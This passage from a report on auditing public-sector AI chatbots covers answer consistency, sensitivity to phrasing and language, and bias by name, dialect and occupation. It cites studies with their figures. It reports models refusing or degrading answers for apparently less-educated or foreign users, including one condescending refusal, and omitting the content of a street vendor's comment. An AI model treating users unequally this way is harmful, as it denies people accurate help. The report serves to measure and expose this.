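| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Even the best of these would move many people a long way up or down the queue. The answers that most influenced the rankings also changed from one ranking to the next. Living in a car slightly lowered a family's place in Llama's first ranking and raised it in the second. Both models' rankings correlated only weakly with the official scores, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22.

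Run-to-run variation may not be the only cause of the low correlations. Each ranking used a random 40% of the possible pairs, and the paper does not say whether both runs used the same ones. Each single adult was still in about 130 comparisons, so a model applying a stable standard should produce fairly similar rankings. But a model that tended to pick whichever household was listed first could produce two unrelated rankings without changing its answer to an identical prompt. Whatever the cause, such a ranking is unsuitable for allocating housing.

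The same paper includes a more direct repeat test. Eight mostly larger models, among them GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B, chose between the two households in each of ten published pairs, ten times for each version of the prompt. Their choices within a pair were stable, but when they saw only the household data, they sometimes favoured the household at higher risk of becoming homeless again and sometimes the one at lower risk. Repeating a prompt would not reveal this inconsistency.

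The two tests used different models and tasks, so they do not show that model size caused the difference. Pinhanez and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving every model the same multiple-choice questions. At a temperature of 0.3, the instruction-trained version of Llama-3-8B was consistent on 79% of questions and Llama-3.3-70B on 98%. At 1.0, the figures were 50% and 94%. The small model's average accuracy fell by only three percentage points between those temperatures, so an accuracy test would have missed most of the change in consistency.

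### Repeat runs in 2026

Newer models are much more stable when they have to choose between fixed options. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, 50 medical dilemmas with two defensible recommendations each. Each model answered each case ten times at a temperature of 1. The median model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of cases. The two options appeared in random order, so some of the remaining variation may be due to the order rather than chance. The cases were also deliberately hard, and the doctors in the study often disagreed on them.

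*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used bank customers' complaints, which are closer to administrative decisions. The models had to decide whether a customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. When GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, was given the same texts again at a temperature of zero, 97.2% of its decisions matched those from an earlier date. Priest also tested Jev, a decision model that returns a probability for each permitted option instead of writing text. The option Jev rated most probable changed in 2.5% of repeats.

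Other tests of decision models give similar figures. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) put 1,273 questions to each model three times. Jev chose the same option all three times on 98.1% of the questions, and the range across models was 92.3% to 100%. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, four of five models made the same choice on all 50 repeated questions, but a model with no changes in 50 pairs could still have an average disagreement rate of up to about 6%.

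In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Jev graded the same student answers five times, and about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. The verdicts that changed all had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6, as expected from the softmax arithmetic. This suggests that a public body could find most of its unstable decisions by looking for probabilities near the cut-off.

Answers on a scale are less stable. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations rated responsibility and similar matters in healthcare on five- or seven-point scales, ten times per condition. The typical model gave its most common rating in 63% to 84% of runs, depending on the question. That level of consistency would be poor for a benefit assessment that awards points, although the paper's description of it as quite uniform is fair by comparison with random guessing.

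Amounts can vary widely too. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had models divide a social budget six times with the same prompt. For Germany, Claude gave pensions anything from 15% to 26%, while Grok stayed close to 14.8%. This is an extreme case because no rule determines the right share, and a benefit formula would leave far less room for variation. For amounts, the tester should report the range as well as the disagreement rate, because differences of one pound and a thousand pounds each count as one disagreement.

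Open-ended summaries are the least stable of all. Bagal and colleagues gave eight recent models the same 100 pieces of customer feedback and asked, ten times each, for the main reasons people wrote, their biggest problems and their most common requests. The models used their default reasoning settings. The researchers matched themes with similar names and measured how much two lists differ with

churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

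where K₁ and K₂ are the lengths of the lists and M is the number of themes they share. Two lists of five with two themes in common have a churn of 0.6. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest average, at 0.62, followed among the models with enough valid outputs by GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.71, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest at 0.88.

These figures depend on how strictly the software matches names. In a second set of runs with Fable, churn was 0.36 under the loosest rule and 0.81 under the strictest, so some of the apparent changes are probably different labels for the same complaint. Even when a theme appeared in two of Fable's lists, the number of people said to have raised it differed by 12% on average. The feedback came from a single company, but public bodies give models much the same task when they ask for a summary of consultation responses. An official who ran such a summary twice might find that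 three of the five main concerns had changed.

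## Measuring the effect of wording and writing skill

Citizens who write well may get better answers from a chatbot than citizens in the same circumstances who write badly. To check for this articulacy advantage, a public body needs a separate paired test for each of four features of a message: surface errors (spelling, grammar and punctuation), register (how formal or polite the message is), the language of the request, and completeness (whether the writer knows which facts to state). People often confuse these features because poor writing tends to combine them.

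| Feature | Change to the childcare question | Mistake to avoid | Fair result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface errors | Add misspellings, drop capitals and commas | A typing error in "£99,000" | Same substantive answer |
| Register | Replace "Could you please advise whether this will affect" with "will this mess up" | A vaguer name for the scheme | Same substantive answer |
| Language | Translate the message into Polish | A loose translation of "adjusted net income" | Same substantive answer, in Polish |
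| Completeness | Leave out the words "adjusted net" | Removing two facts at once | A question about the missing fact, or an answer that covers both possibilities |

Errors, register and language are matters of pure phrasing. A misspelled question, a chatty one and a Polish one can all state the same facts, so the rule gives them all the same answer. A message that leaves out a material fact is not equivalent to the complete one, and a different reply to it may be exactly right. (Dialect needs a separate test, because it also signals a person's group.)

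Adding an apology such as "Sorry if this is a silly question" changes only the register of a request, but hedging an income figure makes the information less complete, so the test then measures the effect of completeness instead of wording.

### A fluent and a halting version of one question

A fluent version of the base case might read: "I work full time and expect an adjusted net income of £99,000 this tax year. A pay rise will add £900 before the year ends. My partner works and earns £40,000, our four-year-old lives with us, and we meet all the other conditions. Will the rise affect our Tax-Free Childcare?"

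A halting version might read: "hello, i work full time, adjusted net income £99,000 for this tax year. now boss give me rise, £900 more before tax year finish. my partner work also, earn £40,000. our child is 4, live with us. all other condition ok. this change our Tax-Free Childcare or no?"

Suppose the chatbot tells the first parent that they keep the scheme because £99,900 is under the £100,000 limit on adjusted net income. It tells the second parent, "Good news, you keep your Tax-Free Childcare!" Both decisions are right, but the second answer leaves out one required fact, the limit. If both parents then get another £200 in the same tax year, both lose the scheme, though only the first had been warned about the limit.

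A single pair of answers could differ by chance, so the tester should send each version several times. Suppose the limit appears in 19 of 20 answers to the fluent version and 13 of 20 answers to the halting one. Let p and q be the probabilities that an answer to each version states the limit, here 95% and 65%. One answer to each version will differ on this point with a probability of

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

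which is 36.5%. Two answers to the same version differ with a probability of 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), which average 27.5%. Subtracting the average from the first figure removes the run-to-run variation, and the algebra simplifies to

extra disagreement = (p − q)²

or 9% in this example. So a disadvantage of 30 percentage points adds only nine points to the disagreement rate, and a disadvantage of ten points adds only one. A tester who looked only at disagreement could easily miss it.

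It is better to report both quantities, averaged across many cases. The average of (p − q)² measures phrasing sensitivity, and the average of p − q measures the articulacy advantage. If fluent writing helps in half the cases and hurts by the same amount in the other half, the service is sensitive to phrasing but gives good writers no overall advantage. Many cases are also needed because chance alone would produce a gap as large as 19 against 13 about 4% of the time.

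Bellibatlu and colleagues used a similar design to test model graders. They sent each item four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one, and compared how often a grader's results agreed when the instruction was reworded and when it was repeated. When the task was to rate a summary from 1 to 5, Llama 3 8B's ratings always agreed under the same wording but only 67% of the time across wordings, a loss of 33 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash's ratings agreed only 62% of the time across wordings, but they agreed only 67% of the time under the same wording, so the loss was five points. Because noise can hide sensitivity to wording in this way, the researchers draw no conclusions about a grader whose results agree less than 90% of the time under the same wording. A public body could sensibly adopt the same rule for its chatbot.

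The halting message contains both errors and informal phrasing. If it gets worse answers, the tester can find out why by sending one version with only the errors and another with only the informal phrasing.

### Typing errors in medical messages

The most detailed evidence on surface errors comes from medicine. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) rewrote about 200 patient cases and health questions in nine ways. They gave the messages to four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, and recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or get a test or other resource. To estimate the effect of the rewriting, they subtracted the changes in advice that occurred when they resent the original message.

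The table gives their results for advice on managing at home, in percentage points above run-to-run variation.

| Rewrite | Advice changed | Patient wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |

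Typing errors seem to have made the advice more erratic without making it much worse. The advice shifted towards less care only about one point more often, which is within the margin of error. Writing in all lower case changed the advice less often than typing errors did but caused more harmful errors. A public body that measured only how often answers changed would wrongly rank typing errors as the more serious problem.

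The researchers also tested diagnosis from case descriptions and simulated conversations, where typing errors lowered accuracy by about seven points. Their other rewrites, from extra spaces to swapping the patient's gender, lowered it by between five and nine points. Such different changes had oddly similar effects, so it would be worth checking whether something else differed between the original and rewritten cases.

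### Tone, formality and health literacy

The colourful rewrites had the largest effect, but a small language model wrote them and made the cancer patients' messages about 15% longer. A more dramatic description of pain may also describe worse pain, in which case different advice could be correct.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem by showing the rewrites to doctors as well as to the models. Three doctors judged each version, and no doctor saw two versions of the same case. On the original messages, GPT-4o matched the doctors' majority 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual doctors did. An emotional tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16.

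The researchers then kept only the cases in which the doctors' majority recommendation was the same for both versions. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13 for Qwen2.5 and 14 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The doctors' accuracy hardly changed, but this selection made that almost inevitable. The test is still a good one for the models because it measures whether they change their recommendation when experts do not.

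In the 2025 study, the rewrites led models to recommend less care, while in the 2026 study they mostly strengthened the models' existing tendency to recommend unnecessary care. Different models, rewrites or scoring could explain the difference. A tester therefore can't assume that emotional or untidy writing always pushes answers in the same direction.

Newer models appear to handle informal writing well. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turned 60 low-risk health questions into 4,320 prompts by varying the language, register, signs of health literacy and framing. It tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and graded their answers on scales from 1 to 5. Colloquial and formal questions got almost equally complete answers. The largest difference, 0.04 points, was in how well the answers explained what to do next, and it favoured colloquial questions.

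Signs of low health literacy mattered more. Answers to less technical and less structured questions scored 0.10 points worse for completeness and 0.08 points worse for next steps. All five models also simplified these answers more, leaving out or weakening key content. The gaps are small, but an average loss of 0.10 points could mean that one answer in ten is a full point worse. Medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers, so the problem was omission, as with the haltingly worded childcare question.

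The literacy result probably reflects more than sensitivity to phrasing. Xu and colleagues gave the high-literacy questions both better terminology and clearer contextual details, so some of the advantage may come from the extra information. A public body could separate the effect of wording from that of information by writing a plain and a technical version of each question from the same list of facts.

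### Spanish and English election questions

Differences between languages can be much larger. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models on voting rules in ten US states for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. They asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions per state in English and in Spanish, with web search on. They counted an answer as incomplete if its core was correct but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline, skip a required step or have a ballot rejected.

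The models gave accurate and complete answers to 71% of the English questions and 55% of the Spanish ones. Missing information accounted for about 64% of the gap, though outdated or wrong answers were also more common in Spanish (18%, against 12% in English). GPT-5.5 scored 89% in English and 82% in Spanish, while Meta's Muse Spark scored 61% and 38%. For the question "Can I vote by mail?", the rate of complete answers was 35 points lower in Spanish.

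The Spanish answers were as long as the English ones or longer, so length is a poor guide to completeness. A tester should also record whether the model searched for information. Only a third of the answers that cited no source were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were.

The researchers sent each question only once. With 900 answers in each language, a 16-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but a single pair of answers is weak evidence of how a model handles one question. To check that they had graded both languages by the same standard, analysts compared side by side the 300 answers that differed most between languages.

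Other languages may not show the same gap. In Xu and colleagues' test, Chinese questions got slightly more complete answers than English ones on average, although Llama 3.3 simplified more in Chinese. The results probably differ because good health information exists in both languages, while the detailed rules of an Ohio election are mostly in English. British benefit rules are more like the Ohio rules in this respect. A public body should therefore test each language its citizens use, with a bilingual reader checking that the translation keeps every material fact.

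### When the writer seems less educated

A model might also give a worse answer because the writer appears to have little education. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this by putting different short self-descriptions before the same multiple-choice questions. One invented user was a neuroscientist from Boston. Another, Alexei, wrote in broken English that he came from a small Russian village with "not much school there".

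GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B all scored lower on 817 questions about common misconceptions when users were described as less educated or as non-native speakers. Another test used pairs of user descriptions that differed only in education. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 1,000 science questions.

| Description | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
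| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude lost about 25 points when the Iranian user was described as having little education, but GPT-4 hardly changed. Llama did worse with every user description than with none, even when the user was an educated American, and it did better for the less educated American. Comparing a described user only with an anonymous one can therefore mislead, since almost any extra text might affect the answer.

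Some of Claude's losses came from refusals. In the main experiment, it declined 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.6% of questions that came without a user description. It told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". A tester should count such a refusal as a different substantive answer, because the same model answered the question for other people.

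These results are at most indirect evidence about the effect of bad spelling in benefit questions. The models are from 2024, few citizens describe themselves as Alexei does, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions they used may exaggerate the effect. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design on three newer models and found that the safety of advice about eating disorders depended on the race, gender and body size in the description, but it did not vary education.

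For poor writing to have the same effect as Alexei's description, the model would have to infer education from the message itself. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 18 models to guess who had written 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before a cruise. GPT-4.1 and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most models assumed that the writer was highly educated. Models that guess when told to may not do so while answering an ordinary question, so this shows only that such an inference is possible. If a chatbot gives worse answers to misspelled messages, the tester could add "I have a degree" to them. Better answers would then suggest that the model was responding to apparent education rather than struggling to read the message.

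### Option order, format and the scoring dispute

The order in which a citizen mentions two options can affect a model's answer. "Should I use Tax-Free Childcare or claim Universal Credit?" should get the same answer when the two schemes are swapped. The withdrawn first version of Bellibatlu and colleagues' benchmark always put the right option first, so a grader that always chose the first option scored perfectly. The rebuilt version uses both orders, and a test of a public service should do the same.

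Researchers disagree about how sensitive models are to such changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite earlier work in which formatting alone changed accuracy by as much as 76 points. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates the variation caused by a question's difficulty from that caused by its wording, and finds that wording still matters for larger models and different reasoning settings. Bellibatlu and colleagues report that *Brittlebench* attributes up to half of the variance in a model's performance to rewording. That share also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty, so it does not mean that half of the answers change.

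Hua and colleagues attribute most of the effect of wording to rigid scoring. They report that labelling answer options with numbers instead of letters can completely reverse the ranking of four open models. In their own tests on the same set of science questions, the average correlation between model rankings under different wordings was 0.30 with conventional scoring and 0.92 when a model graded the answers for meaning. For mathematics, software that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as a model grader's, so similar software might also work for benefit amounts and dates.

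Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that a grader may also be sensitive to wording. The table shows how many percentage points of agreement three of their graders lost when the instruction changed, beyond the disagreement that came from repeating the same instruction.

| Grader | Is this statement correct? (yes or no) | How coherent is this summary? (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.6 | 6.2 |
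| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.4 | 33.2 |

Scoring does not explain all of the effect of wording, since some of it remains when people mark the answers. In Hua and colleagues' human check, the marks for 27% of questions depended on the wording. If only one of the 12 wordings gave a different result on each of these questions, two randomly chosen wordings would disagree about 4% of the time across all questions. If the wordings split evenly, the figure would be about 15%. The share of questions with identical marks ranged from 88% for short factual questions to 52% for very hard science questions, so difficult cases should be tested with more rewordings.

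Both groups varied the tester's instructions but not how citizens describe their cases. A public body can keep its own instructions fixed, but it can't control how people write.

### Missing facts and clarifying questions

Knowing what to mention can matter more than writing well. *How User Framing Affects Medical AI Reliability*, a summary of medical research, reports that every model became less accurate when essential clinical information was missing, especially examination findings or test results. The commercial models remained the most accurate but lost more accuracy than the others.

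Answers also depend on whether the user knows what to ask. In Utah, voters have to write four identification digits on a postal ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers explained the signature check. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about postal voting, nine mentioned the digits and only four explained what happens without them. A voter who didn't already know about the rule would probably not learn of it by asking a broad question.

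These requests are not equivalent, so the difference in answers is not sensitivity to phrasing. It can still seriously disadvantage people who don't know the rules. The fair response is often to ask for the missing facts, because any definite answer would rest on a guess about the citizen's case. If only one fact is missing, a conditional answer may be enough, as with Neidle's question. If several are missing, a list of conditions becomes hard to follow and it is kinder to ask.

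The tester can prepare a second message that supplies the missing fact, then measure how often the chatbot asks for that fact or gives a correct conditional answer, and how often its final answer matches the answer to the complete message. The tester can also use the complete message as a control, to check how often the chatbot asks for more information when it needs none. Unnecessary questions waste people's time, and some people will give up.

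The tester should run a fluent and a halting version of the incomplete request, with the same fact missing from both. If the chatbot asks for the missing fact in 18 of 20 fluent conversations but only 10 of 20 halting ones, and guesses in the rest, fluent writers have a 40-percentage-point articulacy advantage.

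## Measuring the effect of names, dialect and occupation

A model may give a citizen a different answer because of their name, dialect or job, even when none of these is relevant under the rule. A public body can check for this by sending the model the same case with different demographic cues and measuring the group gap, which is the average difference in outcome between groups whose cases are equivalent. Social scientists tested employers, landlords and librarians in this way long before chatbots existed.

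### Tests on people

In a correspondence study, researchers send letters that differ only in the sender's name. In the best-known one, from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that job applicants with names associated with African Americans got fewer calls from employers than equally qualified applicants with names such as Emily and Greg.

Such tests have also found unequal treatment in public services. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which librarians gave less complete and less courteous answers to online enquiries signed with African American or Arab-sounding names. A later study of UK libraries found that emails from senders presented as Black African were less likely to get a helpful reply than emails from senders presented as White British.

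Matched-guise experiments apply the same idea to speech. Listeners hear speakers of two languages or dialects and judge their character. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes a 1999 version in which one speaker phoned the same landlords in standard American English, African American English and Chicano English. In mostly white neighbourhoods, the speaker got far more appointments when using standard English.

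### Judging people by their dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the matched-guise experiment for language models. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, and put both into prompts such as "a person who says this tends to be". Then they compared the probabilities of the adjectives that could come next. For a one-token adjective, the measure that Abdullah and Orji use is

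q = log P(adjective | dialect) − log P(adjective | standard English)

which is positive when the dialect makes the adjective more likely.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and found that the models associated African American English with words such as "lazy". When asked directly about African Americans, the same models gave much more positive descriptions. Training on human feedback had improved the direct answers but not the associations with dialect.

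The researchers also invented trials in which a short text by the defendant was the only evidence. The models chose conviction in 68.7% of trials when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of trials with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. Further tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text suggested that the models weren't just reacting to any non-standard writing.

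These results are now mainly of historical interest, because even the newest model in the study dates from 2023. The trials also had no right answer, since a tweet about a bad dream is not evidence of a crime. A stereotype has less room to affect the result when a model applies a benefit rule.

Later work suggests that the associations persist in newer models. Abdullah and Orji gave ten open models 260 statements in four varieties of English and asked what kind of tenant, neighbour or roommate the speaker would be. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than they did standard American English. They described speakers of Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige than Pidgin, more favourably than speakers of standard American English as tenants, but less favourably as the relationship became closer. Prestige therefore seems to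 matter as well as origin. The study measured adjectives rather than decisions. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, though two native speakers checked them.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models tended to prefer standard English continuations even after text in African American English. This may not matter much in a chatbot's reply, but it could change the facts in a summary, because "he be working nights" describes a habit and "he is working nights" may describe only this week.

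Dialect does not always disadvantage the writer. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two open models refused more often when users stated a Black identity, but almost never refused when users wrote in African American English.

### Four kinds of cue for the same group

Most tests use a single kind of cue, usually a name, and treat the result as the effect of race or gender. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether other cues would give the same result. They started with 501 questions about health, pay and legal rights, such as whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. They varied the symptoms, jobs and cities to produce 14,440 questions, then added the cues to create 14.8 million prompts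 for the models Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

The cue was a first name, African American English, an earlier conversation or a stated identity such as "Black male". The researchers put names and stated identities in a short note before the question, like a fact a service had stored about the user. For each question, they subtracted the model's average answer without a cue from its average answer with one. They then calculated how strongly these shifts correlated across questions.

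| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Black and White users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |
| Same group, different kinds of cue | 0.66 |
| Same group, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, name and stated identity | 0.84 |
| Same group, dialect and any other cue | 0.49 |

The kind of cue therefore affected the pattern of answers more than the group did. But a correlation of 0.98 does not mean that both groups got equally good answers. If a model recommended exactly $1,000 less to every Black user, the correlation would be 1. The format probably also explains part of the similarity, because any note before a question can change the answer, whatever name it contains.

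Tonneau and colleagues measured the group gap by dividing the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, separately for each of the nine combinations of model and task. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results, one favouring Black users and the other White users. The same happened for gender. Names and earlier conversations mostly gave ratios close to 1, whereas dialect and stated identities often showed a gap.

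A test that used names alone could therefore miss a gap that affects people who write in dialect, or find one in the opposite direction. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that a test with a single cue would get the direction wrong in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. They count a direction as wrong if it differs from that of most cues, which is a weak standard because the majority may itself be wrong. Some of the opposite results were also small. The largest dialect effects were in OLMo, with ratios between 0.92 and 1.08.

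To find out why the cues differed, the researchers asked the models to guess each user's race. The table shows how often two of the models identified a user with a Black cue as Black.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Name, depending on the list | 4.7% to 11.2% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

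The race the model guessed predicted its answers better than the race the cue was meant to signal. GPT-5.2's salary recommendations differed by about $1,240 depending on which race it guessed. But a model can treat members of a group differently without identifying the group. OLMo never identified users of African American English as Black, but it had the largest dialect effects of the three models. It was presumably reacting to the wording itself, and the dialect versions did have a lower reading level. The result is the same for the citizen, and the law on indirect discrimination may apply to it.

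The dialect comparison measures the effect of writing in the dialect rather than the effect of being Black, a weakness that is hard to avoid. The White users' questions were in standard English, which many Black people also write.

### Public comments and the street vendor

Occupation gets less attention than race or gender, but it had the most consistent effect in a study of government work. US agencies must consider public comments on proposed rules, and some now use AI to process them. For *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) collected 182 real comments on two environmental proposals and removed everything that identified the writers. They then added a first sentence to each comment giving a name and a job, and signed the comment with the same name.

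The researchers used 16 names, four each for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian commenters, divided equally between women and men. They paired each name with two occupations, financial analyst and street vendor, to create 32 identities. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta summarised every version of the comments at a temperature of zero. Including summaries of versions with extra spelling and grammar errors, this produced over 106,000 summaries. Software scored each summary's tone, length, reading level and similarity in meaning to the original comment.

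Summaries of the street vendor's comments were about 1% less similar to the original, 0.7 school grades simpler and about 3% more positive in tone. All eight models lost more of the meaning when the commenter was a street vendor. The gap was largest for Anthropic's models, at about 1.3%, and smallest for Google's, at about 0.9%. The effects on similarity and reading level also held with two other summarising instructions.

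The loss was 1% and the typical difference was a slight rephrasing, but a few summaries left out nearly everything in the comment. One model summarised a comment in detail when it had no name or job attached, but when the same comment was attributed to a street vendor, the model wrote only "No further substantive feedback was provided." An official who read only that summary would never see the argument. For a public body, the share of summaries that omit a material point is therefore a more useful measure than average similarity.

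Part of the measured effect may come from the job titles themselves. The reading-level formula is

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

and "financial analyst" has three more syllables than "street vendor". If a 100-word summary mentions the job once, this adds about 0.35 grades, half of the reported gap. Mentioning a street vendor could also make a summary less similar to a comment about environmental rules. A tester can avoid both problems by deleting names and jobs from the summaries before scoring them.

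Kim and colleagues also report that the occupation effect changed by 0% when they analysed the names individually. This is weak evidence that the effect is real, because each name appeared equally often with both jobs, so the average effect of the job could hardly change. The agreement between models, instructions and agencies is better evidence. An exploratory test suggested that the size of the effect varied by race.

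The race effects were inconsistent. Three of the four Asian names changed the summaries more than average, but Hung Nguyen did not. Among the Black names, Darnell Washington changed them more than average and Tamika Jefferson less. A study with one name per group could have found an above-average effect or not, depending on the name it used. Gender had no detectable effect on any of the four scores.

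The extra errors hardly mattered either, which fits the evidence that newer models handle surface errors well. But the gap between the two jobs seemed wider for comments with weaker arguments. If this holds up, the effects of writing skill and occupation reinforce each other, and studying them separately will underestimate the disadvantage of a street vendor who writes badly.

### Care records and library enquiries

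Gender affected how at least one model summarised English care records. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) made male and female versions of social workers' descriptions of 617 older people from a London local authority. He left out texts about domestic violence or sex-specific medical conditions, because changing the gender would have changed the case. Four models then summarised both versions at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries.

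Llama 3 showed no significant differences between the male and female versions, but Google's Gemma gave men's health problems more prominence. Its summaries of the male versions contained about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health. "Complex" appeared 167 times in the men's summaries and 105 times in the women's. In one pair, the man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman's mentioned only "health complications".

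Checks found very few invented diagnoses, so the differences came mostly from omissions in the women's summaries. These summaries also had a more positive tone, which could harm the women because care depends on need. An official who saw only the summaries might think that the man needed help more urgently. Rickman did not test this, and both newer models date from 2024, but the omitted facts are material to a care assessment.

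Wang and colleagues found much less in library enquiries. They had six models answer emails from senders with different university roles and names that signalled twelve combinations of sex and ethnicity. The emails asked for articles on a topic, the origin of a sports team's name or a city's population in two different years. The researchers looked for words more common in replies to one group than another. They found no differences by ethnicity and only a minor stereotype about women in one model. The models did, however, adapt their tone and vocabulary to the sender's role.

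This is encouraging for simple enquiries, which require little judgement from the model. The test is less informative about accuracy. If a model gave one group the wrong population figure in the same polite sentence, comparing vocabulary would probably not reveal the error.

### Stated and disguised identities

Models may be more careful when a prompt looks like a fairness test. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave 14 models 100 everyday moral dilemmas. One version stated the gender and ethnicity of the people involved, and another required the model to work these out from a logic puzzle. The researchers compared both with a version that gave no identity, and counted how often adding the identity turned a decision against the person.

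Disguising the identity raised the rate of such harmful changes by 4.4 percentage points, while changes in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. The increase remained when the researchers counted only puzzles the models had solved correctly. They conclude that models are fair partly because the identity label prompts fair answers.

That may be right, but the decisions became less favourable on average for both men and women and for every ethnic group, including White people. The main result is therefore a change in how models treat everyone, not a gap between groups. Three models, including GPT-4o, instead became more favourable when the identity was disguised. Solving a puzzle may also affect a model's judgement for reasons unrelated to identity. A tester who borrows this method should add a puzzle about something irrelevant, such as eye colour, to check for this.

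### Why the findings conflict

A test can find no effect because its cue is too weak. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues on seven models, using questions that included eligibility for government benefits. Names in the system prompt produced significant differences between groups in one of 24 comparisons, while statements of age, gender or ethnicity in the user's message produced them in 20 of 24. The models may have treated such a statement as a request to tailor the answer. Tests that use stated identities can therefore overestimate the effect on ordinary citizens.

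Weeber and colleagues report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, compared with 0.66 in the study by Tonneau and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, which are bound to be similar because most questions get much the same answer whatever the cue. Tonneau and colleagues correlated only the changes that the cues caused. Both teams conclude that a tester should use several cues.

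Every realistic cue also carries other information. A name can suggest class as well as ethnicity, a dialect changes the grammar and tone of the whole message, and a job suggests income and expertise. The street vendor's disadvantage could come from low status, or from financial analysts writing more about regulation in the models' training texts. Kim and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

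The size of the gap also depends on the task. For *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two people for benefits such as a promotion or a loan. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped, and the models chose the woman in 56.4% of cases. For bad outcomes such as eviction, they chose men and women about equally often. Rozado mentions an earlier study in which models favoured women when comparing two CVs but rated men and women about equally when they saw one CV at a time. The same model may therefore show no gap as a chatbot answering one citizen at a time, but show one when it ranks applicants for housing.

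Finally, Gemma and Llama 3 gave different results on the same care records, so a reassuring result for one model is weak evidence about another. A public body has to test the model it uses, with its own instructions and documents.

### Choosing the cues and the question

The tester should first check which cues reach the model. People often sign letters but rarely give their name in a chat, where dialect and occupation are more likely to appear. If the service stores names or earlier conversations, the tester should put the cue where the service would put it.

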